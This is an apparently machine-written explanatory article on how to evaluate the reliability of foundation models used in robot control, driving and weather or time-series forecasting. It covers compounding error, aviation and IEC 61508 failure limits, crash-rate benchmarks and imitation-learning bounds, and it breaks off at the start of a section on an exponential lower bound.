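# Reliability of foundation models in multi-step physical control and forecasting

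## The models, and why many steps are harder than one

A foundation model is a large neural network that its developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The best-known ones produce text, but in the past few years companies and research centres have used the same approach to build models that output motions for robot arms, paths for cars, global weather forecasts and predictions of electricity demand. These models run for many steps, and each output can affect the next input. A mistake can make a robot break a dish or a car hit a cyclist. To judge whether such a model is reliable enough to use, evaluators therefore need to measure its performance over whole runs as well as on single outputs.

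### Four kinds of model

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot motions. One current example is π0.7, which the robotics company Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2026. According to *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues), the model takes up to four camera views with up to six past frames each, the positions of the robot's joints, and a text prompt. The prompt gives the task and can add the current subtask and the desired quality of the work on a scale of 1 to 5. The model outputs an action chunk, a sequence of 50 movement commands predicted from one set of observations. Most of the company's robots carry out 50 commands a second, so a chunk covers one second of movement. These robots execute only the first 15 or 25 commands before a new chunk takes over, so they respond to new camera images two or three times a second. One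 platform, a pair of UR5e industrial arms, runs at 20 commands a second, so a chunk covers two and a half seconds. Gemini Robotics 2, which Google DeepMind (2026) released in July, extends the approach to whole humanoid bodies that walk and crouch.

Driving models have much the same design. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) has 34 billion parameters and typically takes in four recent frames from each of six cameras, plus text and a record of the car's own motion. It outputs a path of 64 positions and orientations for the car, one for each tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds, and a short text giving causes for the manoeuvre. The model nearly fills the memory of an 80-gigabyte data-centre chip, and NVIDIA presents it partly as a teacher model that developers can use to train compact models that run in the car. A test of Alpamayo 2 Super therefore does not yet measure how any system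 on the road performs, whereas a test of Waymo's robotaxis would.

The weather example comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which put version 2 of its ensemble model into operation on 12 May 2026. According to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2* (2026), the model works on a grid of about 31 km with 14 atmospheric levels. It takes in recent states of the atmosphere and outputs the state six hours later. It then uses its own output as input, repeating the process until it reaches day 15 after 60 steps. ECMWF starts a new forecast four times a day, each an ensemble of 51 runs that together represent the range of possible outcomes. "Foundation model" is a slightly loose label here because the pretraining data are all weather (a reconstruction of the years 1979 to 2022), but ECMWF does pretrain the model on that record and then fine-tune it on its own more recent analyses.

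The fourth kind, the pretrained time-series model, is the least specialised. Amazon's *Chronos-2* has only 120 million parameters. It takes up to 8,192 past time steps of some quantity, plus any relevant information the user already has about the future, such as tomorrow's temperature forecast, and predicts up to 1,024 future steps. Each step is as long as the interval between the user's readings, so with hourly data the history can cover eleven months and the forecast six weeks. For each future step, the model outputs 21 quantiles, which are values that the real outcome should stay below 1%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 99% of the time (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025, *Chronos-2*). It can predict all the future steps in a single pass, without using its first prediction as input for the second. Amazon's worked example forecasts electricity prices 24 steps ahead. *Time Series Foundation Models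 for Energy Load Forecasting on Consumer Hardware* (Simeone, 2026) benchmarks the model on electricity demand forecasts, which grid operators depend on.

### Closed loop, open loop and world models

A policy is a rule that turns observations into actions. π0.7 is a policy, and so is Alpamayo 2 Super when a car follows its paths. A rollout is one run of a policy or forecasting model over many steps.

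A policy runs in closed loop if it acts on a fresh observation at every step, and in open loop if it carries out planned actions without looking again. Real systems mix the two. On a robot that takes 50 commands per second, π0.7 runs in open loop for the 0.3 or 0.5 seconds it spends on each chunk of actions, and in closed loop from chunk to chunk. If a cup starts to slip just after a chunk begins, the remaining commands in that chunk don't adjust for it. Computing the next chunk also takes time, so Ai and colleagues train the model with simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds to help it handle the lag.

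"Open-loop" and "closed-loop" also describe tests, in a slightly different sense. In an open-loop test of a driving model, developers feed in a recorded scene and measure how far the predicted path lies from the recorded one. The recording can't show how other traffic would respond to the model's path. In NVIDIA's example, the path takes the car into the next lane, but the neighbouring car keeps to its recorded track. A closed-loop test executes each action in a simulator, renders new camera images and queries the model again. The two tests can show different amounts of progress. On 1,434 difficult recorded samples, Alpamayo 2 Super's paths were off by 0.911 metres on average, counting the best of six attempts, against 0.916 metres for the earlier Alpamayo 1.5 Nano. In NVIDIA's closed-loop simulator, where higher scores are better, Alpamayo 2 Super scored 1.50 ± 0.13 and Alpamayo 1.5 Nano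 scored 1.37 ± 0.10. That gap is proportionally wider, although the error ranges overlap.

Engineers can write such a simulator by hand or learn it from data. A learned simulator, called a world model, predicts what will happen next given the actions taken, and developers can train or test a policy inside it. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* describes the risk that friction, visibility or human movement may be simpler in the simulation than outside it, so that a policy does well in testing and then fails. A world model can also help during operation. π0.7 can use a small one that takes the current camera views and the subtask and generates pictures of how the scene should look shortly afterwards, which give the policy a visual goal in addition to the written one.

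### Control and forecasting

In control, the model's actions change the world, which then supplies its next input. In forecasting, after the first step, the model takes in only its own predicted state, and the atmosphere does not respond to the forecast. ECMWF starts a new run every six hours from a new estimate of the real atmosphere, however wrong the previous run becomes by day 10. A robot gets no such restart. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that a failed attempt may damage an object or leave the robot in a state from which it cannot continue its original plan.

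Even in a weather model, only some errors carry over into the next step. Errors in wind, temperature and most humidity fields do, because these fields are both input and output. Rain and cloud are output only, so a wrong rainfall figure on day 3 does not by itself affect the forecast for day 4. In version 2, ECMWF made vertical wind speed output-only as well, and it says this improved vertical wind forecasts.

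Forecasting and control are different uses, and the same model can serve both. In *Time-series Foundation Models for Predictive Control*, Amria, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) study a heat-pump controller that relies on Chronos-2. They use model predictive control, in which an optimiser considers possible sequences of heating settings, a model predicts the room temperature that would follow from each, and the controller picks the sequence with the best predicted result. They call forecasting "observational" because it concerns what will happen under the usual controller, and control "interventional" because it concerns what would happen under other settings.

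Given 21 days of data from the ordinary operation of a simulated house, Chronos-2 forecast the room temperature very accurately. But its forecast did not change when the planned temperature of the heating supply was shifted by 6 degrees, which does change the room temperature in the simulator. An ordinary controller chooses its settings based on the state of the house, so the effect of those settings is hard to separate from other influences in the data. When the settings were deliberately varied during the 21 days (control engineers call this excitation), Chronos-2 recovered much of the response.

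To measure this, Amria and colleagues simulate several futures that start from the same point and differ only in the heating settings. They then fit a line relating each future's predicted deviation from the average to its real one. The slope of that line, the response gain, is near 1 if the model gets the size of the effect right and near 0 if the settings make little difference to its predictions. A longer history of ordinary operation reduced the forecast error but did not improve the gain. Fine-tuning on data from other buildings helped, but excitation was still needed.

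The usual accuracy score can be close to irrelevant for control, but a model can still be useful there. With two days of ordinary data, Chronos-2 ran heat pumps in 17 held-out buildings better than a linear model did, on a combined measure of energy and discomfort, probably because two days are too few to fit a linear model well. With five days of data, it did worse than the linear model. The National Academies' *Foundation Model Challenges* (2025), written about the US Department of Energy's uses, similarly argues that for power grids and fusion reactors, predictive fit is not enough where decisions depend on what an intervention would do, and that validation has to include the controller.

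### The arithmetic of many steps

If a task has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single failure ruins the task, then the task succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time. For a 100-step task to succeed 99% of the time, each step must succeed with probability equal to the hundredth root of 0.99, or about 99.99%. A good shortcut for finding the allowable failure rate per step is to divide the tolerable failure rate for the whole task by the number of steps.

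| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

What counts as a step is a choice. One of the sample prompts that Ai and colleagues print sets the length of a vegetable-peeling task at 8,000 commands. At 50 commands a second that is 160 seconds, or 320 chunks if the robot executes 25 commands from each. At 99% per chunk, the formula gives a success rate of about 4%. If the steps are five subtasks of the "pick up the peeler" kind, 99% per step gives 95%. A per-step figure means very little until someone has said what the step is. (For weather the formula has no natural reading at all, since no six-hour forecast is simply right or wrong.)

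The formula underestimates the success rate of systems that can recover from errors. A robot that misses a cup can often reach for it again. If it fully recovers from a share r of its errors, each step ruins the task with probability (1 − p)(1 − r) instead of 1 − p. With p at 99% and r at 90%, success over 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. But recovery depends on detecting the error. Gao and colleagues note that a gripper can close without securing the cup, so closure alone does not confirm a secure grasp. Some errors, such as dropping and breaking a glass, also cannot be undone.

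The cup example also shows why independence is a doubtful assumption. The grasp may have missed because the estimate of the cup's position was out of date, because the grip was unsuitable for the cup, or because the movement came too late. If the position estimate was the cause and isn't updated, the second attempt will miss too. Three attempts with a 90% chance of success each would succeed at least once 99.9% of the time if they were independent, but only 90% of the time if whatever made the first attempt fail also made the others fail.

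Correlation can also make the formula underestimate success. A policy might work perfectly in 99 kitchens but fail at every step in the hundredth because of glare off the worktop. Its average success rate per step would be 99%, and it would complete 99% of its 100-step tasks, far more than the 37% the formula gives.

Errors that overestimate reliability are more dangerous. One easy mistake is to multiply the failure rate of a model by that of the safety layer that checks it. If each misses 1% of hazards and their misses are independent, both miss 1 in 10,000. Stanford Law School describes a pallet that blocks the one camera view both rely on. The safety layer then confirms the model's mistake, and the joint rate could be as high as 1 in 100. Another mistake is to measure p on recordings in which a competent human kept everything on course. Once the policy is in control, small deviations that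 aren't failures themselves can lead to situations where its success rate is lower than p.

The formula can be far off. If each step succeeds in 99% of real rollouts, the chance that all 100 steps succeed can be anywhere from 0 to 99%, depending on how the failures are distributed. It is zero if every rollout contains exactly one failure, and 99% if all the failures fall in the same 1% of rollouts. If each step succeeds 99.99% of the time, the chance is at least 99%, however the failures are correlated, because 100 chances of 0.01% add up to at most 1%. A per-step rate of 99.99% is therefore enough for 99% reliability over 100 steps, provided it is measured on the policy's own rollouts, but a system that recovers well may not need a rate that high.

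### Three difficulties

*Post-AGI Physical World Foundation Models*, a proposal for models of industrial processes, lists compounding errors, distribution shift and rare events among the reasons physical decisions are hard. Most research on reliability deals with at least one of these.

Compounding error is error that grows over a rollout because earlier errors change later inputs. Suppose a self-driving car drifts a hand's width towards the kerb. The next camera frame is a little unlike the training data, in which drivers mostly kept to the middle of the lane, so the next steering command is slightly worse and the car drifts further.

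Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained or calibrated on and the conditions it is used in. As Gao and colleagues put it, recognising a new cup does not establish how to grip it. A robot trained only on ceramic mugs might identify a paper cup correctly and then crush it.

Rare failures are hard mainly because the data contains very few examples of them. Very few hours of recorded driving, for example, show a child running out between parked cars after a ball. A model can therefore handle that situation badly and still have an excellent average score, and a road test of ordinary length will probably end before the situation occurs once.

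## Stating the reliability claim before testing it

A developer might report that a policy has "95% success". An evaluator cannot test that figure without knowing what counts as success, under what conditions, and what happens in the other 5% of cases. Two robot arms can have the same success rate even though one fails by stopping and the other by hitting people. The developer should write down the full claim before testing, because once the results are in, it is tempting to decide that a foggy day was outside the test or that a collision was a hardware problem.

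### The parts of a claim

A reliability claim starts with an operating domain, the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work. For a car, these include the streets, speeds and weather. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) summarises a UK call for evidence in which many respondents wanted any assessment to cover the specific domain, including its bad weather. An operator should be able to check the domain's limits, so "visibility above 100 metres" is better than "good visibility".

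The reliability claim also needs a definition of failure. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to wash a cup. It can complete every washing motion and still leave the cup dirty, so cleanliness needs its own test. They also treat autonomy, meaning how little human help the robot needs, separately from safety. If a technician had to nudge the cup into place, the claim should specify whether that run counts as a success. A broken finger is a much more severe failure than a dirty cup, so each grade of severity needs its own limit.

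The claim then needs a unit of exposure (the amount of use against which evaluators count failures) and a horizon (the period the claim covers). The choice of unit can make the same failure rate look better or worse. An arm that fails once in 10,000 tasks will fail about once a week if it does 60 tasks an hour around the clock.

Each limit consists of a tolerated rate and a confidence level. At 95% confidence, a system whose true failure rate is above the tolerated rate has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. The number of trials needed depends mostly on how low the tolerated rate is. Finally, the comparator is what the system would replace or compete with, such as human drivers or a physics-based weather forecast.

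### Failure rates that engineers tolerate

Civil aviation grades its limits by severity. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator for makers of large aircraft, gives these limits for each "failure condition", such as the loss of a particular function:

| Severity | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some physical discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less |
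| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

A probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour is one event in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the figure from past accident rates. Faults in aircraft systems caused roughly four accidents per 10 million flight hours, and the target was less than one, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. The derivation assumes that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

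The 10⁻⁹ figure is therefore a limit for one failure condition, and the target for all of an aircraft's systems together is a hundred times looser. A developer who borrows an aviation figure for a robot has to say which of the two it is. For a learned policy, a limit on all serious failures together seems better, since the failure conditions probably can't be listed in advance. The FAA also warns that meeting the numbers may not be sufficient evidence. With narrow exceptions, it does not accept a design in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe.

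IEC 61508, a general international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, sets out the bands:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Dangerous failures per demand |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
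| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

The per-demand column is for functions that rarely have to act. The standard defines safety integrity as a probability of working "under all the stated conditions, within a stated period of time", so a safety integrity level means little without a stated operating domain and time horizon.

A level also applies to a safety function, such as stopping an arm when someone comes close, and not to the whole robot. Fowler argues that the failure rate of a safety function cannot by itself show whether the overall risk is tolerable. Suppose an arm swings towards someone once in ten years and the stop function fails on one demand in 1,000. The arm then hits someone about once in 10,000 years. If a retrained model swings the arm towards people once a year, it hits someone about once in 1,000 years, even though the stop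 function is just as reliable. A safety function can also add risk by acting at the wrong moment, as when a car brakes hard for a shadow and the van behind hits it.

For cars, the usual reference is the record of human drivers. *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes In 2024* (2026), from the federal road safety agency NHTSA, reports 1.19 deaths and 74 injuries per 100 million vehicle miles in the United States in 2024. That is one death per 84 million miles. *Quick Facts 2024* reports 6,180,241 police-recorded crashes that year, or about 187 per 100 million miles.

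The death rate fell from 1.34 in 2022 to 1.10 in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. A fleet that was slightly safer than human drivers in 2022 could therefore be more dangerous than them in 2025, even if its own death rate stayed the same. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, although the rate for the first half of 2025 was also lower than that year's full figure.

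The figures also depend on what is counted. *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, from the non-profit National Safety Council (NSC), gives 1.12 for the same six months. The NSC counts deaths up to a year after a crash, whereas NHTSA stops at 30 days. The NSC also estimates 13.1 million crashes for 2024, about twice the police figure, because it includes unreported ones. A taxi company that compared its own police-reported crashes with the NSC total would look about twice as safe as it is.

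An evaluator would understate the taxi company's reliability by comparing its fleet's crash rate with the national rate of 187 crashes per 100 million miles. Each crash is included once in the national rate, but most crashes involve more than one vehicle. The 6.2 million police-reported crashes of 2024 involved 10.9 million vehicles, so a human-driven vehicle was in about 332 crashes per 100 million of its own miles. A fleet that crashed exactly as often as human drivers would therefore look 77% worse than them.

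### A robot arm working beside people

The limits in this claim are illustrative, and a factory would set its own from a risk assessment:

> With software version 4.2, the arm sorts rigid objects of up to 2 kg at one bench, under the installed lighting, with up to two trained adults within reach. It injures someone badly enough to need a doctor less than once per million operating hours, and touches someone unintentionally, without injury, less than once per 10,000 operating hours. It damages an object in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks, and leaves a task unfinished or needs human help in fewer than 1 in 20. Each of these limits holds over the next 12 months with 95% confidence. The arm also injures people no more often than the pre-programmed arm it replaces.

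The original "95% success" remains as the fourth limit, where it causes few problems. On its own, it would allow three failures an hour at 60 tasks an hour. If one failure in 1,000 is a blow that sends someone to a doctor, such a blow would happen every 333 hours, or 3,000 times as often as the claim allows. The figure could also leave out the blow, because an evaluator who checks only whether the object ended up in the right bin will record a success even if the arm hits someone on the way.

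### A five-day heat warning

For a forecast, the errors that matter depend on the decision it supports. Suppose a city can open cooling centres before a heatwave. Opening them costs C, whether or not the heat arrives. If the heat arrives and the centres are closed, the city suffers a loss L that opening them would have avoided. With a probability p of dangerous heat, staying closed costs pL on average. Opening is cheaper when C is less than pL, so the city should act when

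p > C / L

Under the cost-loss rule, the city should act when the probability exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss it would avoid. With a cost of 10,000 and an avoidable loss of 100,000, that threshold is 10%. At a probability of 30%, the city would pay 10,000 to avoid an expected loss of 30,000, but at 5% the expected loss avoided would be only 5,000. If the centres could prevent only 40,000 of the loss, the threshold would rise to 25%.

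The rule requires calibrated probabilities. If dangerous heat follows 15% of the forecasts that give it a 6% chance, the city will stay closed when it should open. The rule also requires a value for L. Choosing one is uncomfortable when the loss includes deaths, but any threshold implies one. Acting at 10% means accepting nine false alarms for each real heatwave among forecasts of exactly 10%.

The model with the lower average error can be the worse one for a particular decision. Suppose that five of 100 summer days are dangerously hot. Model A is off by 1 °C on the 95 ordinary days and forecasts the five hot ones 4 °C too cool, for an average error of 1.15 °C. Model B is off by 1.5 °C every day. Suppose also that A never puts the chance of dangerous heat at 10% or more, while B does so on all five dangerous days and on ten harmless ones. A city would lose 500,000 if it followed A's forecasts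 but spend 150,000 if it followed B's. For a different decision, such as how much electricity to buy on an ordinary day, A could well be the better model.

A full claim might read:

> From May to September, the model gives the probability, five days ahead, that the temperature at the city's main weather station will exceed 38 °C. The city acts when that probability is 10% or more. In ten past summers that the model did not train on, the city would have acted before at least 9 in 10 of the days above 38 °C, no more than 4 in 5 of its warnings would have been false alarms, and the temperature exceeded 38 °C after 10% to 20% of the forecasts that gave a 10% to 20% chance of it. Each of these three statements holds with 90% confidence, treating each heatwave as one event. The city's total costs and losses would also have been lower than with the physics-based ensemble.

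A vague reliability claim is badly inadequate for heat forecasting. If 5% of summer days are dangerously hot, a model that never forecasts dangerous heat is right 95% of the time while missing every dangerous day.

### A driverless taxi

> With software version 9, the taxi carries passengers inside the ring road, on streets with speed limits of up to 40 mph, day and night, but not in snow or when visibility is below 100 metres. Over the next 12 months, it will have fewer than 0.8 crashes per 100 million miles that kill someone, fewer than 45 that injure someone, and fewer than 160 that reach police records. These limits count every crash the taxi is in, whoever is at fault, and each holds with 95% confidence. The taxi will also have fewer injury crashes per mile than unimpaired human drivers on the same streets in the same year.

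These limits are about half the 2024 US rates for human-driven vehicles, which work out to 1.7, 93 and 332. A year of driving may be far too little to show that the first limit is met.

A company could instead say that 95% of trips end without incident, or even 99.99%. If the average trip is five miles and the remaining 0.01% end in a crash, the taxi crashes once every 50,000 miles. That is 2,000 crashes per 100 million miles, six times the human rate.

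### The average driver or a careful one

The comparison with unimpaired drivers is the most disputed part of the claim. In 2022 the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in Britain, set out three possible standards for automated vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an at-fault accident, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone they consulted wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they did not agree on anything beyond that. In June 2026 the government proposed the careful and competent standard in its consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026). A draft United Nations regulation has similar wording.

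The main argument against using the average driver as a benchmark is that the average includes people who shouldn't be driving. In 2023, 12,429 of 40,901 US road deaths were in alcohol-impaired-driving crashes, according to Traffic Safety Facts. Without those crashes, the death rate would drop from 1.26 to about 0.88 per 100 million miles, assuming that drunk drivers cover a small share of the miles. A fleet with a rate of 1.0 would be safer than the average driver but less safe than the average sober driver. Several respondents to the Department for Transport also called the human benchmark unambitious and pointed to the stricter scrutiny of rail and aviation.

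Averages also mix very different roads and drivers. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, warns that averages can mask the effects of experience, impairment and driving conditions. A self-driving taxi that never leaves a dry, well-mapped city could beat a national average that includes icy country roads and still be worse than the local drivers.

But there is a crash rate only for the average driver, not for a careful and competent one. The Department for Transport cites Waymo research that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer bodily injury claims. The department reads this as evidence that these US vehicles are better than an average human driver. It is more cautious about whether they match a careful and competent driver, noting that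 an operator's comparison with an "ideal" driver may resemble that standard under some definitions.

"Careful and competent" is already the legal test of whether a person is driving safely, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains. The test describes behaviour, and the draft British principles cover vehicle control, hazard handling, traffic rules, interaction with other road users and adaptation to road conditions. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete standard, that of a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner. Assessors can check such behaviour before a launch, when the vehicles have driven few miles. The Department for Transport then assumes that a fleet of vehicles that behave this way will make the roads safer.

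That assumption is the weak point of the behavioural approach. An examiner can infer a lot from watching a person drive for an hour, because people who drive well for an hour rarely fail to see a lorry in the next. A learned policy might drive well for an hour and then fail to see one, and every car with the same software would share the fault.

Some respondents wanted a standard higher than "careful and competent". A survey by the consultancy DG Cities found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support. The department objects that nobody has defined one measurably, and that stricter requirements would delay vehicles that could already prevent injuries. The argument about delay depends on evidence that the vehicles are safer, which testing the claim is supposed to provide.

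A claim can use both comparators, as Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 suggests. The Act requires principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent drivers and for roads to be safer overall. Behavioural tests can keep a bad system off the road before it has a crash record. After launch, comparing its crash rate per mile with that of unimpaired drivers in the same domain, where the data exist, can show whether those tests missed something.

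## How a controller's errors grow from step to step

Most robot policies start with imitation learning. People demonstrate a task many times, and a model learns to predict their actions from the robot's sensor data. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, treats every recorded moment as a separate training example, with the observation as the input and the demonstrator's action as the target. Developers can then measure the policy's error on demonstrations left out of training.

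That measurement leaves out the situations that the policy's own errors lead to, as with the car that drifts towards the kerb. This distribution shift would happen even if the lighting, the objects and the room never changed. Theorists have proved that, under different conditions, the resulting loss can be independent of the length of the task, grow with its square, or grow exponentially. An evaluator therefore has to work out which conditions a given robot meets.

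### The T²ε bound

Suppose a task has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and a policy trained to imitate an expert chooses a different action from the expert's at a fraction ε of the steps in the expert's own runs. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved that the policy's total penalty can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε.

Until its first mistake, the policy has acted as the expert would, so it is in a state that the demonstrations cover, and the error rate ε measured on them applies. The chance of at least one mistake in T steps is therefore at most Tε. After the first mistake, the policy may be in a state unlike anything in its training data, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, making at most T mistakes in total. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most Tε × T = T²ε.

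With an error rate of ε = 0.001 per step and T = 100 steps, at most one run in ten contains a mistake, and each of those runs loses at most 100, so the average loss is at most 10. Multiplying the error rate by the number of steps would give only 0.1. The average loss reaches 10 only if every mistake comes at the first step. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the worst case is about 5. In both cases, doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the possible loss.

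### Letting the policy make its mistakes in training

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". Developers first train a policy on an expert's demonstrations. The policy then takes control, and the expert supplies the action they would have taken in each state the policy visits. The developers add these examples to the data, retrain the policy on all of it and repeat. After a few rounds, the data include the situations that the policy's mistakes lead to.

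The benefit depends on how much harm a single mistake does. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If a policy's error rate is ε on the states it visits itself, its excess cost over T steps is at most uTε. With ε = 0.001, T = 100 and u = 1, this bound is 0.1, compared with 10 for T²ε. If the expert needs up to five costly steps to recover from a mistake, u is 5 and the bound is 0.5. But if a wrong action can break a glass that the rest of the task depends on, u can be as large as T, which raises the bound to T²ε.

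The comparison makes DAgger look slightly better than it is. DAgger's ε is measured over a wider and messier set of states, where a low error rate is harder to achieve. Its guarantee also adds a constant that shrinks only with more rounds of training and may not be small compared with a loss of 0.1.

In practice, DAgger worked well on games. Ross and colleagues trained a simple steering controller for a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. With plain cloning, more laps of expert driving did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart had stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from a distance, so the training data never showed Mario standing against one.

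The effect was much smaller in a handwriting task, where the policy reads a word letter by letter and uses its previous guess to help identify the next letter. Cloning got 83.6% of letters right and DAgger 85.5%. Only a small part of each input came from the policy's own output, so a wrong guess had little effect on later ones.

### When the length of the task does not matter

DAgger is hard to use on a physical robot because a half-trained policy has to act, and an expert has to label thousands of situations that the policy led to. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning from demonstrations alone, which requires neither, can have a loss that does not depend on the number of steps, T.

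Their version of cloning uses the logarithmic loss, which is standard for language models. If the policy gives the expert's action a probability p, the penalty at that step is log(1/p). With n demonstrations from a deterministic expert, the trained policy falls short of the expert by at most

8R · log(2N/δ) / n

where R is the most reward a whole run can earn, N is the number of candidate policies, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For a task that either succeeds or fails, R is 1. With 1,000 demonstrations, a million candidate policies and δ at 5%, the success rate is at most 14 percentage points below the expert's, whether the task has ten steps or 10,000. (A neural network has far more than a million possible settings, so the number is only an illustration.)

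The proof counts the runs in which the policy and the expert disagree, instead of the steps at which they disagree. The two behave identically up to their first disagreement, so the chance that a run contains one is the same whichever is in control. Drifting into unfamiliar states cannot raise this chance, because the drifting starts after the first disagreement. Training with the logarithmic loss lowers the chance by an amount that depends on the number of demonstrations.

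These results are consistent with those of Ross and Bagnell, who take ε as given and ask how much loss it can cause, whereas Foster and colleagues ask how small training makes it. If a tenth of runs contain one mistake each, ε is 0.001 for a 100-step task and 0.0001 for a 1,000-step task. If every step earns its own reward, R equals T and the possible loss grows in proportion to T, which is still much slower than T².

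The guarantee requires that one of the candidate policies match the expert exactly and that the policy use the same parameters at every step, as neural networks normally do. If the expert acts partly at random, the loss shrinks more slowly, with the square root of n. Under the same conditions, Foster and colleagues prove that no method can improve on cloning in all cases, even one that can question the expert as DAgger does. In their experiments on an Atari game and a simulated walking robot, policies trained on longer runs came at least as close to the expert's performance as those trained on shorter ones.

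### Continuous commands

Counting disagreements with the expert makes sense for button presses but not for continuous commands such as steering angles, where a policy that outputs 10.001 degrees when the expert chose 10 has disagreed. A cloned policy will almost never match such numbers exactly, so almost every run contains a disagreement and the bound is useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner given n examples can estimate a smooth function to within about 1/n and still fail to match it exactly at practically every point. Rounding commands into bins does not solve the problem, because the rounding error can itself grow from step to step.

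With continuous commands, what matters is how the machine responds to a small error. Let x be a robot's distance from its intended path, and suppose that one step later the distance is

x' = 1.2x + u

where u is the command. Left alone, the robot drifts 20% further off at every step. The expert plays u = −0.7x, which halves the distance each time. If every demonstration starts on the path, the expert stays there, and the recordings contain nothing but x = 0 and u = 0.

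Two policies learn from these recordings, and both output a small error ε at x = 0 instead of zero. One has the expert's response to deviations and plays u = −0.7x + ε. The other responds too weakly and plays u = −0.1x + ε. Their distances from the path are:

| Steps | Response of −0.7x | Response of −0.1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ε | ε |
| 10 | 2ε | 16ε |
| 20 | 2ε | 57ε |
| 50 | 2ε | 1,160ε |
| 100 | 2ε | 138,000ε |

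Here x is the robot's error at one step, x' is its error at the next, and ε is the new error added at each step. With the strong response, x' = 0.5x + ε, and the error settles at 2ε. With the weak response, x' = 1.1x + ε, and an error that starts at zero reaches 10ε(1.1ᵗ − 1) after t steps. If ε is a millimetre and the robot takes 50 commands a second, the weak policy is more than a metre off after one second.

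Both policies have an error of exactly ε on the expert's data, so evaluators could not distinguish them using more held-out demonstrations of the same kind. They could do so by pushing the robot off its path. Ten steps after the push, the strong policy has removed 99.9% of the displacement, while the weak one has made it 2.6 times as large. This test is easy to run, and evaluators should run it early.

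Control theorists describe the difference between the two policies in terms of incremental stability. Take two runs of the same system, one with states xₜ and inputs uₜ and the other with states yₜ and inputs vₜ. The system is exponentially incrementally stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that, for every such pair of runs,

‖xₜ₊₁ − yₜ₊₁‖ ≤ Cρᵗ‖x₁ − y₁‖ + the sum over k from 1 to t of Cρᵗ⁻ᵏ‖uₖ − vₖ‖

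In other words, the effect of any past difference in the starting state or the inputs fades by a factor ρ at every step. The robot has this property with the strong policy, where C = 1 and ρ = 0.5, but not with the weak one. A plant (the machine being controlled) is open-loop stable if it has this property with no controller reacting to its state. The plant in the example is not open-loop stable, because without a controller differences grow by 20% a step.

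Simchowitz and colleagues show that if a learned policy and the real plant are stable together, the loss is at most a fixed multiple of the policy's error on expert data. But the demonstrations may not contain enough information to find such a policy. Suppose the plant in the example might instead be x' = −1.2x + u, with an expert who plays +0.7x. Demonstrations that start on the path look the same for both plants. A response u = kx returns the robot to the path on the original plant only if k is between −2.2 and −0.2, and on the alternative only if k is between 0.2 and 2.2, so any k the learner chooses fails on at least one plant.

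### The exponential lower bound

Simchowitz and colleagues formalize this ambiguity in a two-part theorem. In both parts, the expert and the plant are smooth and deterministic, and the plant is stable when the expert controls it. The learner sees only demonstrations, does not know how the plant works, and could achieve a small error ε on the expert's data.

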